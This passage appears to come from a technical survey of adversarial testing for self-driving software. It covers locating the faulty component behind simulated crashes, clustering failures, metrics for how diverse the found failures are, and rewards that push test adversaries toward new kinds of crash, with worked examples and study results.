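| *Teach-to-Crash*, 60 mph | Any difference in planned positions or speed bands | 409 | 405 |
| *scenoRITA*, collisions | Features at the moment of impact | 411 | 386 |
| *BehAVExplor*, left turns | Manual judgement of behaviour and reason | 78 | 8 |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | Sequence of manoeuvres | about 200 | about 12 |

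### Why similar crashes can have different causes

Ideally, engineers would group failures by the underlying fault, so that each group needs one repair. But they can't reliably infer the fault from what happened on the road. Modular driving software passes information from perception to prediction, planning and control, and a mistake at any stage can lead to the same crash.

In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) inserted faults into Apollo and showed that similar crashes can have different causes. Several faults could make Apollo hit a vehicle ahead in its lane: perception could miss the vehicle or misjudge its distance, prediction could get its path wrong, planning could choose the wrong speed, or control could send the wrong acceleration command. Grouping by geometry or manoeuvres could put all these crashes together,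 although the repairs belong in different parts of the software.

Conversely, one fault can have different effects in different surroundings. *DriveFuzz* describes a driving policy that could not plan a new route after missing a waypoint and attempted impossible manoeuvres to get back to it. Depending on the location and nearby objects, the vehicle collided or drove out of its lane. In Kuutti and colleagues' car-following experiment, two different attacks similarly exploited one flaw in how the follower responded to distance.

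To find the faulty component, Wan and colleagues replace one component at a time with an idealised version that uses the simulator's own data, then rerun the scenario. If the violation disappears, the replaced component was responsible. They have no ideal planner, so they test planning by idealising the prediction, localization and control components together and checking whether the violation remains. The method identified the right component for all eight real bugs in their test set, taking at most about 17 minutes for each. It needs a policy with separate components, so it does not suit a single neural network that maps camera images directly to steering. It may also work less well when two components both contribute to a violation. In one *DriveFuzz* bug, perception measured distances from the centre of the ego vehicle and planning ignored the vehicle's size, so the vehicle's bumper hit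 an obstacle during a turn.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for the faulty software setting behind an accident. It first changes the traffic until the accident disappears, which identifies the road user that triggered it. It then restores the traffic and changes the software's settings. In one example, a car stopped inside a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked slightly like a red light. The software estimated a probability of about 0.2 that it should brake, which was above its braking threshold of 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but changing the speed limit did not. A setting that prevents one accident is not necessarily the right repair, because a higher threshold could also make the car ignore some real red lights.

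Both methods need a scenario that the simulator can replay. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to analysing recorded incidents, but an adversary's failures already come from a simulator. The main drawback is time. At 20 minutes each, 200 failures would take 67 hours, while one failure from each of 12 clusters would take four hours. One example per cluster is enough only if every failure in the cluster has the same cause. After a repair, the tester can replay the whole cluster, and any failures that still occur may have another cause.

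### The edit distance between two crashes

Humeniuk and colleagues represent each failure as a list of codes, one for each time step. Code 6 means the adversary cuts in, 7 means it slows down in the ego vehicle's lane, 999 means the cars collide, and 0 means none of the listed events occurs. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two lists is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

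Take these two crashes:

- A: 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999
- B: 0, 0, 6, 0, 7, 7, 7, 999

Turning A into B takes two edits, so the distance is 2. The first deletes one of the three zeros at the start, which gives 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, and the next replaces the second zero after the 6 with a 7. One edit isn't enough because B is one item shorter, which requires a deletion, and has an extra 7, which a deletion can't add.

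In both crashes the adversary cuts in, brakes and is hit, with slightly different timing. Two more examples show how much timing affects the distance:

| Compared with A | Sequence | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| B: earlier cut-in, longer braking | 0, 0, 6, 0, 7, 7, 7, 999 | 2 |
| C: no braking | 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 999 | 2 |
| D: longer wait before braking | 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 | 3 |

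C leaves out a manoeuvre, yet it is as close to A as B is, and closer to A than D is. Humeniuk and colleagues say that similarity depends on how many high-level events differ, but with one code per time step it also depends on how long each event lasts. Removing the zeros and merging repeated codes would turn A, B and D into 6, 7, 999 and C into 6, 999, so the distance from A would be 0 for B and D and 1 for C. This also loses information about timing, which matters because braking immediately after a cut-in leaves the ego vehicle less time to react than braking several seconds later.

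The codes can also be ambiguous, because the program adds them when two events happen in the same step. If the ego vehicle changes lanes into the adversary's side (code 1) while the adversary is slightly ahead and braking in the same lane (code 7), the sum is 8, which is also the code for braking in a different lane.

### The Dynasto study

Humeniuk and colleagues used these methods in *Dynasto*, published in March 2026, to test two driving policies in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional highway simulator. In the first of two search stages, they train an adversary by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each available action. The reward is higher for collisions that pass the temporal-logic validity rules. Each training episode starts with both cars at 25 m/s and the adversary 32 to 80 metres ahead. For every valid failure, the program saves the starting conditions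 and the adversary's actions.

Then a genetic algorithm searches for other starting conditions in which the saved actions also cause a valid failure. Each candidate consists of 11 numbers: the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of each car, and the index of a saved failure. The simulator sets up the cars and replays the adversary's actions from that failure, while the driving policy under test reacts. The algorithm scores the outcome with the same reward, combines the better candidates, makes small random changes and repeats the process. The adversary can no longer react to the ego vehicle in this stage, but the search can reach speeds and positions that the adversary never encountered in training.

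The total budget was 4,000, with 3,000 for training and 1,000 for the genetic search. Humeniuk and colleagues call these units steps in one place and test executions in another. Executions seem more likely, since 4,000 time steps would cover only 100 full-length episodes, too few for the number of failures they report. They ran each method at least 10 times.

*Dynasto* found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the learned adversary alone, although the detailed results show a gain of about 78 percent for one of the two policies. It also found about 20 percent more clusters than a version that trained the adversary and searched over starting conditions at the same time.

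After removing duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues linked each failure to its nearest neighbours by edit distance. Each link has a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance, so sequences two edits apart have a weight of one third. The Leiden algorithm then divided this network into clusters, favouring divisions with high modularity, where links within clusters have much more total weight than they would if links were random. The researchers chose the number of neighbours using about 100 scenarios that they had labelled and sorted into seven clusters.

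The researchers grouped the failures into about 12 clusters for each driving policy. They watched recordings from representative clusters and described five patterns, so several clusters may share a weakness. In one pattern, which occurred with only one policy, the ego vehicle moved to avoid the adversary, then changed lanes while the adversary was still beside it.

The Leiden algorithm puts every failure into a cluster. Humeniuk and colleagues prefer this to density-based methods such as DBSCAN, which often leave many outliers for people to inspect. But an outlier may be the only example of a rare failure mode, and assigning it to a larger cluster can hide that mode. A tester using Leiden should therefore also look at the failures with the weakest links to the rest of their cluster.

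The most informative comparison for diversity replaced the genetic search with randomly chosen starting conditions. The genetic search found significantly more failures (31 percent more for the second policy) but only about 10 percent more clusters, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both versions found new patterns, so the extra variety seems to come mostly from varying the starting conditions rather than optimizing them. The genetic search may still have a small advantage in clusters, since about 10 runs can easily be too few to detect one.

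These results come from scenarios with two vehicles on a straight highway in a 2D simulator, and from driving policies trained for only 8,000 steps. The thresholds also depend on small hand-labelled sets of 50 scenarios for the validity rules and about 100 each for duplicate removal and clustering. A tester would need new event codes and a new labelled set before relying on the number of clusters in city traffic, where pedestrians and several vehicles interact at once.

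## Measuring how many kinds of failure were found

The ranking of two searches can depend on how the tester measures diversity. Some measures only count failure modes. Others also include how evenly the failures are spread across those modes. Still others are based on the distances between failures and don't use modes at all.

Suppose adversary A finds 100 failures, 97 in one mode and one in each of three others. Adversary B finds 40 failures, 10 in each of the same four modes. To compare distances as well, suppose the descriptor is the point of impact on the ego vehicle, measured from 0° at the front to 180° at the rear, and the four modes are at exactly 0°, 60°, 120° and 180°.

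| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 40 |
| Failure modes | 4 | 4 |
| Share of six 30° cells filled | 67% | 67% |
| Shannon entropy | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Effective number of modes | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 7° | 77° |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 30° | 30° |
| Star discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.97 | 0.25 |

A finds more failures, but B scores better on every measure that depends on how many failures each mode contains. They score the same on the other measures.

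### Modes and grid cells

The simplest measure is the number of modes or clusters with at least one failure. Humeniuk and colleagues found about 50 percent more of these with *Dynasto* than with the learned adversary alone, a smaller gain than in the number of valid failures. The count tends to grow with running time, so a slow search can catch up with a fast one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) instead plots the number of distinct crashes against testing time and uses the area under the curve, which is larger when a method finds crashes early.

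A descriptor grid needs no clustering. The tester divides each descriptor into ranges and calculates

coverage = filled cells / all cells.

The cell boundaries are arbitrary. With 30° cells, crashes at 59° and 61° fill two cells, while crashes at 61° and 89° share one. The number of cells also multiplies with each descriptor. Five descriptors with ten ranges each give 100,000 cells, so 1,000 failures can fill at most 1 percent of them. A single mild failure is enough to fill a cell. The QD score, used in grid-based search, also accounts for the quality of the best solution in each cell.

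### Entropy and the effective number of modes

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the failures fall into the modes. If pᵢ is the share of failures in mode i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For A, this is −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.17. For B, it is ln 4 = 1.39. The exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of modes, which is the number of equally common modes that would have the same entropy. For A, this is about 1.2.

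Evenness also matters to an engineer who needs only one example of each mode, because A was lucky to find all four. If each of A's rare modes turns up in 1 percent of failures, another run of 100 failures would find all four modes only about a quarter of the time. Another run of B would almost certainly find them all.

Many studies divide the entropy by its largest possible value to get a number between 0 and 1. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) pooled the failures from all the methods they compared, clustered them, and divided each method's entropy by log K, where K is the number of clusters. In one experiment, they searched for tracks on which a simulated car would leave the road. A genetic search found 42 failures on average, but the entropy of the car's paths was 13 percent of the maximum. A hill-climbing search found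 11 failures, with an entropy of 87 percent. The genetic search reached 70 percent of the clusters and the hill-climbing search reached all of them, so this is a real case much like A and B.

Counting modes also favours whichever method found more failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) corrects for this by drawing equally large random samples from each method's failures, repeating this 20 times and averaging the results. The paper is not about driving, but its correction works for any search. A sample of 40 of A's failures would contain 2.2 modes on average, against B's four, so the two methods no longer tie. This comparison measures how varied a method's failures are for their number. A tester should also report how many modes the method found with its whole simulation budget, which the comparison does not measure.

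### Distances and empty regions

Mean pairwise distance needs no modes at all. For N failures, it is the average distance over all pairs:

mean distance = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over i < j.

This measure can be high even when there are few kinds of failure, as long as they are far apart. If B's 40 failures were split evenly between 0° and 180°, the mean distance would rise from 77° to 92°, although the number of modes would fall from four to two.

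Dispersion measures the largest empty region. It is the radius of the largest ball in descriptor space that contains no failure, or

dispersion = max over x of (min over i of d(x, xᵢ)).

In the example, the largest gaps lie between neighbouring modes, and the middle of each gap is 30° from the nearest failure. A hundred more crashes at 0° would not change this. Nor would a new kind of crash at 30°, because two equally large gaps would remain. Corso and colleagues describe dispersion as potentially too conservative and hard to compute in many dimensions. They give an alternative that averages over a grid of n points with spacing δ:

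coverage = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ,

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest failure. With grid points every 30°, both adversaries score 0.57, and a crash at 30° would raise the score to 0.71.

Star discrepancy measures the departure from a uniform spread. For each region, the tester compares the share of failures inside it with its share of the space, and takes the largest difference:

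D* = max over B of |failures in B / all failures − volume of B / total volume|.

For A, the narrowest region around 0° contains 97 percent of the failures and almost none of the space, so D* is 0.97. Corso and colleagues define D* as the maximum over all possible regions, but the standard definition allows only boxes that share one fixed corner of the space. Without that limit, tiny regions drawn around each failure would give every search the worst score. Corso and colleagues subtract D* from 1 to get a coverage score.

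A uniform spread of failures may be the wrong goal. If the driving policy fails only at angles below 30°, the failures found by even a complete search have a star discrepancy of at least 0.83.

### Pairs of categories in WM-Cov

A set of failures can cover every value of each category and still miss some combinations. Suppose a tester records the manoeuvre (cut-in or braking) and the road surface (dry or wet) for each crash. A cut-in crash on a dry road and a braking crash on a wet one cover both manoeuvres and both surfaces, but only two of the four pairs.

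Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, combine the two kinds of coverage. Their method evaluates tests run in generative simulators, which use learned models to produce traffic or sensor images. It assigns each recording to categories such as driving conditions, type of interaction, level of risk, behaviour and failure mode. For each dimension d, Cov_d is the share of its permitted categories that the recordings contain. Cov_pair is the corresponding share for selected pairs of dimensions, such as behaviour and failure mode. The total is

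Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair.

The tester chooses the weights w_d, which add up to 1, and α, which sets the balance between single categories and pairs. In the example above, equal weights and α = 0.5 would give a score of 0.75. Different weights can change the ranking of two searches, so the tester should fix them beforehand and report each part of the score separately.

WM-Cov also distinguishes the conditions the tester requested from those that occurred. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime encounter between cars, which should not count as coverage of rain or pedestrians. The recording must also be plausible and not an artefact of the simulator.

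Cui and colleagues tested this on 1,219 simulated events, 690 of which were artefacts. Each selection method could choose 100 events:

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| Highest coverage | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing by risk alone produced only valid failures but covered little, while choosing by coverage alone selected many artefacts. WM-Cov chose no artefacts, which is unsurprising because its selection formula penalises events labelled as artefacts. The result mainly shows that coverage is misleading when invalid events count towards it.

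WM-Cov's coverage score ignores how many failures fall into each category, so A and B would tie. It also depends on human judgement. Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 recordings, and only 41 percent matched exactly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. The labels matched completely on which recordings were artefacts, but most disagreements were about whether a failure was a duplicate, which affects any count of failure modes.

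### Clusters in SimFusion

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) report both failure coverage and entropy in *SimFusion*. Their search uses a fast, simplified simulator where its result is predicted to match that of a slow, realistic one, and uses the slow simulator elsewhere. They pooled the failures found by four methods and clustered them by features such as minimum distance and maximum deceleration. Failure coverage is the share of these clusters that a method reached.

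In an emergency-braking scenario with a crossing pedestrian, SimFusion reached 94 percent of the clusters, with an entropy of 43 percent. A method that used a learned model to predict outcomes and skip some simulations reached only 11 percent of the clusters, but had an entropy of 91 percent. The number of failures does not explain its low coverage, because it found 164 per run on average, while a search using only the slow simulator found 76 and reached 60 percent of the clusters.

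These entropy figures cannot come from Biagiola and Tonella's formula, although the study cites their paper for the measure. Under that formula, a method that reaches 11 percent of the clusters could score 91 percent only if there were billions of clusters. Sorokin and colleagues probably divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters that each method itself had reached. With this version, a search's score can fall when it finds a new mode. For example, a search with 50 failures in each of two modes scores 100 percent, but one more failure in a third mode lowers the score to 68 percent. The effective number of modes rises from 2.0 to 2.1 in the same case, so it is safer to report that figure alongside the number of clusters.

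The clustering can also leave out rare modes. Sorokin and colleagues set a minimum cluster size of three for the braking scenario and six for a more complex highway scenario. A kind of braking failure that all four methods together found only twice would not form a cluster, so missing it would not lower any method's coverage. Every braking test also involved a pedestrian crossing a straight road, so SimFusion's 94 percent is a share of the known variations on that encounter.

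### Spread of impacts in COSTER

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, measure the spread of collisions without dividing them into modes. Their method, COSTER, places an extra vehicle in contact with the ego vehicle, then works backwards to reconstruct how it got there. They report the standard deviation of the collision point's angle around the ego vehicle and of the relative speed at impact.

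| Method | Spread of collision points | Spread of collision speeds |
|---|---|---|
| COSTER | 86.2° | 4.75 m/s |
| CAT | 80.1° | 3.14 m/s |
| SEAL | 70.8° | 3.31 m/s |
| Adv-BMT | 29.9° | 3.37 m/s |

CAT and SEAL change the paths of vehicles already in the scene, while Adv-BMT inserts a new vehicle at a random offset from the ego vehicle. When Kim and Choi kept their own path generator but used Adv-BMT's random placement, the spread of collision points fell to 31.6°. COSTER's wide spread therefore comes mostly from where it places the extra vehicle. The moment of contact matters less, since the spread was still 70.2° when COSTER picked that moment at random.

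A standard deviation measures how widely the impact angles are spread, not how many kinds of crash there are. It is 86° if half the impacts are at 86° on the left and half at 86° on the right, and also 86° if impacts are spread evenly from 149° on the left to 149° on the right. The measure also leaves out the manoeuvres before the crash, and the experiment covers only collisions between vehicles. COSTER starts from a collision it has constructed, so the figures describe the variety of its scenarios, not the number of weaknesses in a driving policy.

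### How the descriptors change the result

Coverage reflects only the features the tester measures. If the descriptors are impact angle and speed, a search can fill every cell without including any wet roads. Adding road surface (wet or dry) as a descriptor would then halve its coverage.

The ranking of two search methods can reverse depending on whether diversity is measured from the tests or from what happened in them. When Biagiola and Tonella clustered the track shapes in their driving experiment, the genetic search had an entropy of 98 percent and the hill-climbing search had 84 percent. When they clustered the car's paths, the genetic search had 13 percent and the hill-climbing search had 87 percent. The genetic search had found many different tracks on which the car left the road in much the same way. The paths are usually more informative for a tester looking for different kinds of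 failure, but varied tracks help to show how widely one failure occurs.

The choice of K, the number of clusters into which failures are grouped, can also change which method looks best. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned model of the simulation to choose promising tests, reports the number of clusters covered for every K from 2 to 40. On a track-driving task, several other methods covered more clusters than DreamTest when K was small, but DreamTest led when K was large. In another comparison on that task, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 were exact repeats of failures already in the training records. The remaining 3.8 covered 1.1 clusters on average.

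Some studies measure the diversity of all tests, including those that passed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) calculates the entropy of 10,000 generated tests, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applies average dispersion to every sampled point. These figures show how widely a method searched. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) applies average dispersion only to failures, which shows how widely the failures are spread. The two kinds of measure can differ greatly, because a method can test every region and still find just one kind of crash. In *Failure-Based Testing*, a quality-diversity search had low test entropy but found many failures. It also missed a region of failures in a pole-balancing task, and running more tests did not easily fix this.

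### Why nobody knows what 100 percent would be

Some cells stay empty because no possible failure belongs in them. Suppose only 40 of a grid's 100 cells contain possible failures, and a search fills 30 of them. The search has covered 30 percent of the grid but 75 percent of the cells it could have filled. The tester usually does not know how many cells can be filled, and an empty cell looks the same whether the search missed a failure mode or none was possible there.

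Corso and colleagues describe this problem for coverage of a simulator's states. If the adversary can reach only a small part of the state space, maximum coverage is low, and a test that stops only at high coverage never ends. One workaround is to measure growth, the increase in coverage divided by the number of added samples. Low growth, like a flat curve of failure modes, means only that the current search is adding little.

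Experts can remove impossible categories in advance, as in WM-Cov's lists of permitted categories. Even so, the method that pursued only coverage scored just 0.24 on the 1,219 simulated events. Most of the permitted categories and pairs were probably missing from those events, and the score does not show whether the simulator could have produced them.

SimFusion measures coverage as a share of the clusters that the compared methods found between them. This avoids counting impossible cells but leaves out every mode that all the methods missed. A method's score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. If the methods found ten clusters in total and one of them found nine, its coverage is 90 percent. If a new method then finds ten more clusters, the earlier method's coverage falls to 45 percent, even though its results haven't changed.

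For small problems, testers can build a nearly complete reference set of failures. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an automated parking system across the whole space of three adjustable quantities and kept all the failures. The quantities were the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed, and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking. Their measure, Coverage Inverted Distance, is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure a search found, so lower is better.

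By this measure, a widely used genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, covered the failures no better than random testing. Adding a reward for diversity and replacing part of the population with new tests narrowed the gap by 52.1 percent on average across the parking system and a digit-recognition system, but the algorithm still did not beat random testing. According to the study, this is because NSGA-II looks for the best trade-offs between several objectives, and these make up only a small part of the region where the system fails.

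The reference set quickly requires too much computation. SimFusion's highway scenario has 11 adjustable quantities, and testing every combination of ten values for each would require 100 billion simulations. At the slow simulator's average of 320 seconds per test, that would take about a million years. For most driving policies, the tester therefore has to report the number of modes found and how the denominator was chosen, or use statistical estimates of the modes not yet seen.

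### Weighting by likelihood or severity

All the mode counts above treat a frequent scrape and a rare fatal crash as equal. A weighted version of coverage is

weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the modes found / sum of the weights of all modes.

If the weights are the modes' probabilities on real roads, the score is the share of total failure probability that comes from the modes the search found. This is useful for estimating overall risk. But if one mode accounts for 90 percent of that probability, a collapsed adversary that finds only that mode scores 90 percent.

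*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) measures coverage by drawing reference samples from the true distribution of failures and calculating the share that have a generated failure nearby. More of the reference samples come from likely modes, so those modes count for more. This measure also needs a reference set, which may contain no samples from a rare mode.

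How often an adversary finds a failure doesn't show how likely that failure is on real roads. Adversary A finds one kind of crash 97 percent of the time because it has learned to cause that crash, which may hardly ever happen in ordinary driving. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each failure by p/q, where p is the probability of the traffic's behaviour in ordinary driving and q is its probability under the adversary. The correction fails when the adversary has stopped producing a failure mode that can happen on real roads, because q is then close to zero and the sample will probably contain no examples to weight. The model of ordinary traffic used to calculate p may also be least reliable for the rare behaviour that matters here.

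Accounting for severity can change the priority of failure modes considerably. Suppose one mode occurs once per million kilometres at an impact speed of 10 km/h, and another once per 100 million kilometres at 80 km/h. By likelihood alone, the slow crash counts 100 times as much as the fast one. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the fast crash has 64 times the energy. If each mode is weighted by likelihood times energy, the slow crash counts only about 1.6 times as much.

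When the goal is to find different weaknesses, the main measure should be the unweighted number of failure modes, because a rare or mild crash may still reveal a fault with more serious effects elsewhere. Likelihood and severity are more useful for deciding which modes to repair first. Reporting them separately for each mode also lets readers apply their own weights and see which modes are missing. A single weighted score can be high because of one common mode even when others were missed.

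## Rewarding the adversary for failures unlike earlier ones

Under the ordinary reward, the hundredth copy of a crash earns as much as the first. The most direct remedy for mode collapse is to pay the adversary more for a failure that differs from those it has already found. This takes four steps:

1. The adversary runs an episode. If there is no failure, the reward stays as it was.
2. If there is a failure, the program measures its distance from the failures in the archive, the stored set of earlier ones.
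3. The program multiplies the average distance by a weight and adds the result to the reward.
4. The new failure joins the archive, and the next episode starts.

As copies of one crash fill the archive, another copy earns a smaller and smaller bonus, until a different crash pays better.

### The trajectory-dissimilarity reward

In their 2019 paper on reward augmentation, Corso and colleagues compare failures by the paths that road users took. They divide each path into n segments and replace each segment with its average position, c. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching segments:

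D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ‖.

A failure then earns (γ/μ) Σ D(τ, τᵢ) instead of 0, where μ is the number of stored failures it is compared with and γ is the weight of the bonus. The penalties for unusual behaviour and for ending without a failure stay the same.

Suppose the archive holds two crashes and the adversary causes a third. The table gives the pedestrian's positions in metres, first along the road and then across it, with n = 2.

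| Crash | Path | Segment averages |
|---|---|---|
| First stored | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) | (0, 0.5), (0, 2.5) |
| Second stored | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) | (1, 0.5), (1, 2.5) |
| New | (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3) | (0, 0.5), (3, 2.5) |

The new path is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 metres from the first stored path and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 metres from the second. With γ = 10, the new crash earns 15. An exact repeat of the first stored crash earns 5, because it is 0 metres from itself and 1 metre from the other. The adversary therefore does better with the new crash than with the repeat as long as its penalties for unusual behaviour are less than 10 points higher.

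The averages remove most information about timing. Two crashes in which the pedestrian walks the same line, but at half the speed in one of them, have nearly the same segment averages and so count as almost identical.

### The crosswalk experiment

Corso and colleagues tested this reward with two cars and two pedestrians. The cars approach a crosswalk in a single lane, 17 metres apart, with the lead car at 11.1 m/s and the second at 12.5 m/s. Both are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula used in the earlier crosswalk tests. One pedestrian starts on each side of the lane, 3 metres from its centre, and walks in at 0.5 m/s. A scenario counts as a failure if the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car.

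The researchers ran Monte Carlo tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for the 25 highest-scoring failures.

| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and lead car, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Pedestrian and lead car, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Second car too close to lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the ordinary reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk every time and a pedestrian walked up to the car. With the dissimilarity reward, the search also found cases where the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian on the crosswalk or the second car followed too closely. The effective number of modes rose from 1.0 to 2.6. More importantly, ten failures pointed to something an engineer could repair, compared with none under the ordinary reward.

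This is an early demonstration on a single set of starting conditions, against a driver that follows a simple formula. Corso and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the 25 failures come from one search tree, so they are not independent. The ordinary search may also have found other kinds of failure that scored too low to make the list. The experiment also doesn't show how the reward would affect a neural-network adversary. Tree search can keep many different branches at once, while a network trained by policy gradient has to change its one policy to reach a new attack.

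Fifteen of the 25 failures were still the pedestrian's fault. The paper's other reward addresses that problem by counting a collision only if the car drove improperly, but Corso and colleagues tested it separately, with one pedestrian and a neural-network adversary. They left combining the two rewards to future work. The simplest combination would give the dissimilarity bonus only for failures in which the car drove improperly and keep all others out of the archive.

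Two of the same researchers applied the method to a learned driving policy on a three-lane highway in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. Tree search controlled the eight nearest cars, and its dissimilarity bonus was replaced with a reward from a classifier trained on human labels to recognize dangerous states. In one of two starting set-ups, the median share of time in which the ego vehicle responded improperly rose from 21 to 32 percent. The share of dangerous moments also had a wider spread, which the paper describes as more diverse failures, but this does not show that there were more kinds of crash.

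### Novelty search

Averaging distance over the whole archive can give the adversary the same reward for repeating an old crash as for finding a new kind. Suppose the archive holds ten identical crashes of one kind and ten of another, with the two kinds 10 metres apart by the measure above. An eleventh copy of either kind is then 5 metres from the archive on average, and so is a new kind of crash exactly halfway between them.

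Novelty search avoids this by averaging over only the k nearest members of the archive:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ D(x, xᵢ), summed over the k nearest.

With k = 5, the eleventh copy scores 0 and the new kind of crash scores 5. If k is small, one stored example removes most of the bonus for a failure mode. A larger k lets the adversary collect several examples before the bonus shrinks, which can help an engineer who wants to see more than one.

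The original form of novelty search ignores the goal and rewards only behavior that differs from earlier behavior. Most new traffic behavior is harmless, so searching for failures this way would be wasteful, and testers usually combine novelty with a reward for failing.

*RCG* (2025) uses the same distance for the opposite purpose. It chooses an adversary's behaviour by its distance to the nearest known unsafe behaviours, so that the attacks resemble real crashes. This makes the attacks more plausible but does not reward the adversary for finding a kind of crash that the data lacks.

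### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus does not require an archive. The program trains a network to predict something about each state and gives the adversary a bonus proportional to the network's error. Errors are large in unfamiliar states and shrink as the network trains on more of them. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a paper on language models, gives the usual form, which adds this bonus to the ordinary reward at each step.

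One version of the bonus is the error of a model trained to predict the next state. If the traffic is partly random, that prediction never becomes accurate, and the adversary can keep collecting the bonus for familiar situations whose outcomes are random. Random network distillation avoids this. It feeds each state to a network with fixed random weights, trains a second network to reproduce the output, and uses the second network's error as the bonus. The first network always gives the same output for the same state, so the second can learn it, and the remaining error mostly reflects how rarely similar states have come up.

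An adversary receives a dissimilarity reward of the kind above only when a failure occurs, and the reward compares that failure only with other failures. It receives a curiosity reward at every step of every episode, including episodes without a failure. Curiosity can therefore guide an adversary that has not yet caused a crash, but it can also lead the adversary towards unusual traffic in which nothing goes wrong. An archive also lets a tester look up which earlier failure a new one resembles, while a prediction error is only a number.

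*VCAT* (2024) trains an adversarial driving agent by reinforcement learning, with a curiosity bonus to keep it from settling on a local optimum. The goal is to produce varied attacks that make the driving policy more robust. Several driving papers from 2026 use related signals in the driving policy rather than the adversary. For example, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the error in predicting the next state to make a safety intervention more likely in unfamiliar situations.

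### Curiosity in driving tests

The most detailed results for curiosity come from fuzzing, in which a program makes small random changes to stored test scenarios and keeps the promising ones. A fuzzer has no learned adversary that could collapse, but it can still spend its time on variations of one crash. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, present a fuzzer called CureFuzz that uses random network distillation. It chooses which stored scenario to change next with a probability proportional to

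E = exp(−αr) + exp(βi) + γr′.

Here r is the driving policy's own reward, which is low when it drives badly, and i is the average prediction error over the episode. The third quantity, r′, measures how far the final state moves after a tiny change to the starting state. The tester sets α, β and γ.

He et al. tested two driving policies in the CARLA simulator, with five 12-hour runs for each method. On the policy trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz found an average of 295 crashes, and MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that concentrates on scenarios likely to crash, found 120. On a fine grid with 100 ranges per dimension, CureFuzz's crashes filled three times as many cells as MDPFuzz's. With five ranges per dimension, the counts were nearly equal, at 10.0 and 9.0 cells. Without the curiosity term, CureFuzz found 46 crashes in 26.6 of the fine cells. Curiosity therefore increased the number of crashes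 even more than the number of cells, so much of the added variety may come from having more crashes.

An independent comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reran these methods in CARLA in 2026, again with five 12-hour runs. It also tested G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce tests with novel final states. The first two columns of figures below come from He and colleagues, and the last three come from the rerun.

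| Method | Crashes | Fine cells | Crashes, rerun | Input clusters, rerun | Behaviour clusters, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CureFuzz | 295 | 89.4 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| MDPFuzz | 120 | 29.8 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| G-Model | 158 | 20.6 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | – | – | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

The ranking by number of crashes reversed in the rerun. The rerun used a newer, simplified MDPFuzz and a different driving policy, and it counted a failure only if a second, stronger policy completed the same scenario. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

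CureFuzz found crashes under the widest range of starting conditions. The evidence that it found more varied behaviour than random testing is much weaker, because its five runs varied by about 70 percent around the mean of 7.4. Across all three tasks in the rerun, which also included a walking robot and a car climbing a hill, random testing was in the top statistical group for varied behaviour and CureFuzz was in the lower one. In CARLA, G-Model produced the most varied behaviour, although He and colleagues had criticized it for looking only at the final state.

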